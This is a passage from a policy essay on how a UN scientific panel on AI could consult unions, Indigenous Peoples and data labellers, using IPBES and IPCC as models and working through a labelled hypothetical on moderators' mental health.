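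Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggest that people in the industry may share more if they meet the panel regularly. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. For economic effects, the panel has asked for a firmer arrangement, in which developers would give national statistical offices more access so that governments can measure what AI does to jobs and wages. The panel has no power to require this, but governments could do so by law.

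### Whether people accept the findings more readily

People advising other new panels often assume that inclusion builds trust. Several international agencies and governments are planning a panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Global Strategy Lab's *Design Options for Building an Effective Independent Panel on Evidence for Action* (2025) uses lessons from IPBES and the IPCC to set out 11 options for the panel. One would let groups outside government nominate up to a third of the experts, compared with a fifth at IPBES. The Lab expects this to build trust but does not measure whether it has done so anywhere. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) likewise concludes that the panel's success will depend on balancing scientific authority with inclusiveness.

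Velasco and colleagues describe a case that counts against this assumption. More than 400 experts from around the world worked on an assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, in which they recommended ecological farming methods and criticised industrial agriculture. The United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result. A broad team of experts could not make the findings acceptable to governments with strong economic reasons to dislike them.

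Campaigners may also be hard to win over. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls the AI panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already work on the same subjects. A consultation would not answer that objection or settle doubts about money. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A union could give evidence to the panel and still distrust its report because of those ties.

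The better argument for including outsiders is that they can make the findings more accurate, because nobody has shown that consulting them makes the findings more widely accepted. The AI panel may need wider acceptance more than IPBES does, since governments do not approve the panel's text and so have less reason to defend it.

### Rights, interests and the speed of change

Indigenous Peoples have a different standing from most of the groups now seeking influence over AI because they have collective rights and their own ways of checking knowledge. The IIED briefing describes how the Inuit Circumpolar Council used its observer status, review comments and letters to get the IPCC to treat Indigenous knowledge separately from local knowledge. The distinction affects which rights apply, and an AI panel would lose it if it grouped Indigenous Peoples, unions, campaign groups and companies together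 as "stakeholders".

A union has information about working conditions and represents its members' interests. Those members have rights, including the right to safe work, so they have a claim to be heard when the panel discusses them. But a union has no separate standard of proof for mental illness or unpaid wages, so the panel can test its claims in the usual way. A campaign group may represent only its supporters. IPBES's rule on free, prior and informed consent therefore applies directly to recordings of an Indigenous language that a company wants for training data, but not to a union's survey of its members.

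AI also changes much faster than biodiversity. One test gave AI agents 1,507 tasks that involved reproducing known software flaws. According to the panel, the success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year. An IPBES assessment with three dialogue workshops takes several years, so participants' comments on what AI can do would be out of date before publication.

IPBES's methods would also add little to questions about capability, which leave less room for plural answers. Anyone with access to the model can run the 1,507 tasks again and get roughly the same score, whatever their world view. Outsiders can still help choose what to test, as the mistranslated Tigrinya medical phrases show. Whether a system causes harm depends partly on medical evidence and partly on what people count as harm. Judgments about fairness and acceptable risk depend even more on values. An engineer's estimate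 of how many people a benefits system will wrongly refuse does not settle how many refusals are acceptable in exchange for faster payments to everyone else.

That difference makes the cost of participation easier to limit. The panel could publish technical findings quickly without wide consultation, and consult when it writes about harm and fairness. Velasco and colleagues list greater complexity and harder consensus among the drawbacks of IPBES's inclusive approach. IPBES has never calculated the cost of participation separately, so it remains unproven that a panel reporting every year could bear it. This is most plausible if the panel consults on a few well-chosen subjects.

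### An illustration: harm to people who label or moderate data

The following example shows how a panel might assess one such subject. The sources are real, but the UN AI panel has not carried out this assessment, and the conflict between the records and the testimony is invented.

The panel might ask whether labelling or moderating disturbing material damages workers' mental health, how many people it affects, and whether companies' protective measures work. Most of the research is about content moderators, who decide which posts a platform should remove, so the panel would have to judge how far the findings apply to labellers.

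According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. The study also cites extensive research on police officers, social workers and others showing that exposure to other people's suffering can cause trauma, depression and anxiety. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder at a hospital in Barcelona, a single case that can alert doctors to a danger but can't show how common it is.

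Larger studies can provide more evidence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites a survey of 188 moderators as evidence of the distress that moderation causes. The paper is mainly about red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful material so that developers can prevent it. They have to invent such material as well as look at it, so their experience may differ from that of moderators.

Researchers have also begun to study protective measures. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed people in a psychological support programme for 18 months, using their own reports of how they felt. Anyone who resigned in distress may be missing from the later results. The panel would also want to know who employed the researchers. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content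 moderation*, examined altering images to make them less harmful to view, a practice Facebook and other companies have adopted.

In Kenya, lawyers have filed medical evidence in a lawsuit against Meta and the outsourcing company Samasource. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reports that Ian Kanyanya, a senior psychiatrist in Nairobi, diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 moderators. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after stopping the work. This is strong evidence that these people were ill, but it does not show what share of all moderators fall ill, because they were not chosen to represent the whole workforce.

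A company's records could show how many disturbing images each person saw, who took sick leave and who used a counsellor. Researchers could then test whether people who saw more images became ill more often, which neither a case report nor a diagnosis can establish. Outsiders rarely see these records. For *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, the Kenyan newspaper The Standard examined internal e-mails, sworn statements, confidentiality agreements and court records.

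Companies also publish evidence that suits them. The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025) describes a study, commissioned by the labelling company Scale AI, that calls annotators a "key enabler of AI growth". Surge AI, a competitor, faces a lawsuit alleging that it misclassified its labellers as independent contractors. This classification matters to a health assessment because a company may keep no sickness records for people it does not regard as employees.

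**Workers' testimony.** Ephantus Kanyugi has labelled images since 2018 and is vice-president of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, which has about 800 members. He told AFP (2025) that labellers have to zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them for the AI, and that they received no mental health support. A medical questionnaire might not include a question about that task. His account is good evidence of what the work involves, but it cannot show how many labellers do this task or what would have happened to their health in another job.

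| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medical studies | Whether people are ill, and whether illness is linked to the work | Often, how typical the participants are |
| Company records | How much people saw and what help the company offered | Whether the help was usable; what happened to people outside the records |
| Workers' testimony | What the tasks involve and how rules work in practice | How common a problem is and what caused an illness |

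Suppose a labelling company gives the panel records showing that 95 per cent of its workers had access to counselling, while members of a labour association testify that they had none. Both could be right if the company counted only employees and the witnesses were contractors, or if a counsellor was available but workers would have missed their targets by making an appointment. The panel should ask the company about contractors and the witnesses about dates, workplaces and contracts before it treats the accounts as contradictory.

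If the conflict remained, the panel could report it like this:

> Repeated exposure to disturbing material can cause lasting psychological harm. This is well established for police officers and social workers, and established but incomplete for content moderators. Nobody knows how common such harm is among data labellers. One company's records show that 95 per cent of its workers had access to counselling. Workers at the same sites report that contractors had none. The panel asked the company for its records on contractors but did not receive them.

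A labour minister could act on that paragraph, for example by requiring companies to keep health records for contractors. The paragraph does not average the two accounts or treat them as equally good, and its last sentence gives the company a reason to cooperate next time. How much risk a labeller should bear, and for what pay, is a separate question that can't be answered from the records.

### The design options

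The panel could hear from such workers in several ways. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these costs for an AI panel. Capture means that a group with a stake in the findings gains control over them.

| Option | What it would add | Cost | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue workshops | Authors can question people and learn things nobody has written down | High: travel, interpreters and preparation | Medium: whoever invites the participants influences what authors hear |
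| Calls for evidence | Material from many places and in many forms | Low to issue, higher to check | High if numbers count, lower if authors check each claim |
| Liaison authors | Members with the job of finding outside evidence and taking it to every chapter | Low | Low to medium: much depends on a few people |
| Advisory councils | Regular comments on drafts | Medium | High for companies, which can afford to prepare for every meeting |
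| Reserved seats | A share in decisions | Low in money, but governments would have to agree | High: every interest could ask for one |
| Published dissent | Readers can see who disagrees and why | Low | Medium: a well-funded minority may look stronger than its evidence |

Morse and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal, in April 2025, while governments were still negotiating the panel's terms. They wanted 15 to 20 independent experts to write the annual report, with material from four working groups of similar size. The central experts could not include people who currently work for companies or governments, but each working group could include up to three specialists with ties to industry or civil society.

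Two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society, would have met the experts at least three times a year and commented on drafts. Either council could have added a footnote to the report if all its members agreed. A third council, of 40 governments, would have approved the report and could have changed the experts' text by a two-thirds majority. Any one government could have added a dissenting footnote.

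Separate councils for industry and civil society would stop companies from dominating a shared meeting, and readers could see which side a comment came from. But the councils would also let companies see drafts early, several times a year. Under the unanimity rule, any member of the civil society council could block a footnote that all the others supported, while a single government could publish its own. A rule that let a third of a council publish a signed footnote would record dissent better.

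Governments did not set up any of these councils. They also appointed employees of large technology companies, whom Morse and colleagues would have kept out of the central group. Industry therefore has a place at the top of the panel, while unions and communities have no place even as advisers.

Reserving seats for a group does not ensure that it is represented. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, found that the UN counts eight of the panel's members as African, but only three members are based in Africa. Over half the panel is based in Europe and North America. One seat for labour would raise similar questions, since a union official from Germany may know little about data labelling in Nairobi. Companies would then ask for reserved seats as well.

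Liaison authors, a call for evidence and published dissent look like the best combination to start with. The panel could introduce all three under its present terms, and none would give an outside group control over the text. The liaison authors would need help. IIED's interviewees report that the few Indigenous climate scholars active in the IPCC are chronically overcommitted, and the interviewees want a permanent, funded body like IPBES's task force. Workshops are worth their higher cost where the literature is thin and people cannot easily write down what they know, as with data labelling.

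### Delay, lobbying and diluted warnings

Several rounds of dialogue would have delayed the panel's brief on loss of control when governments needed it. Even the next annual report, due by May 2027, leaves little time for consultation. IIED's interviewees warn that Indigenous contributors who join late often have only a token role, so a hurried workshop in March might be worse than no workshop.

The panel can avoid much of this delay by collecting evidence all year instead of starting again for each report. During the IPCC's last assessment, some of its authors published a separate compendium of Indigenous and local knowledge that the assessment could cite. Unions and community groups could keep a similar collection on AI. First-hand accounts may arrive sooner than research. The study of the support programme needed 18 months of data, while Kanyugi could describe the work in an interview.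 French beekeepers similarly gave an early warning about insecticides. The panel would still have to publish some urgent briefs without consultation, and it could label them as such.

Another objection is that people will lobby the panel and present their lobbying as knowledge. In *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally*, Olugbade and McCarthy use the IPCC and IPBES as case studies for a fair AI panel, and cite research that describes such bodies as political by nature. Companies already supply much of the evidence, so excluding unions would not free the panel of interests. Kanyugi's association was preparing a code of conduct for labelling platforms when he spoke to AFP, and Scale AI paid for a report on its own industry. Both organisations have something to gain, but either may be right on a particular point.

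The panel can reduce the problem by asking contributors who funds them and judging each factual claim on its evidence. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish the submissions it receives. That would let readers spot weak claims, but it could also expose workers who have signed confidentiality agreements. The panel could publish a summary of such testimony and let an independent person check the original.

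The most serious objection is that consultation may weaken warnings. People who dislike a finding could negotiate softer wording, or the panel could surround it with so many other concerns that readers overlook it. The bargaining that weakened IPBES's wording on consent took place among governments, which have a veto. An AI panel that consults people without giving them a veto should have less trouble with such bargaining.

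Publishing dissent from an AI panel would let companies exploit weak minority views, as it would at IPBES. Morse and colleagues want reports to include "all credible positions", so the panel would first have to define what makes a position credible.

The problem of crowding cannot be fully solved. A report that covers data labour, water, languages and loss of control has less room for each, and ministers will read only part of it. Separate briefs would help, but the panel would still have to choose which to publish first. It should explain that choice, because a labeller in Nairobi and a safety researcher in London are likely to want different briefs first.
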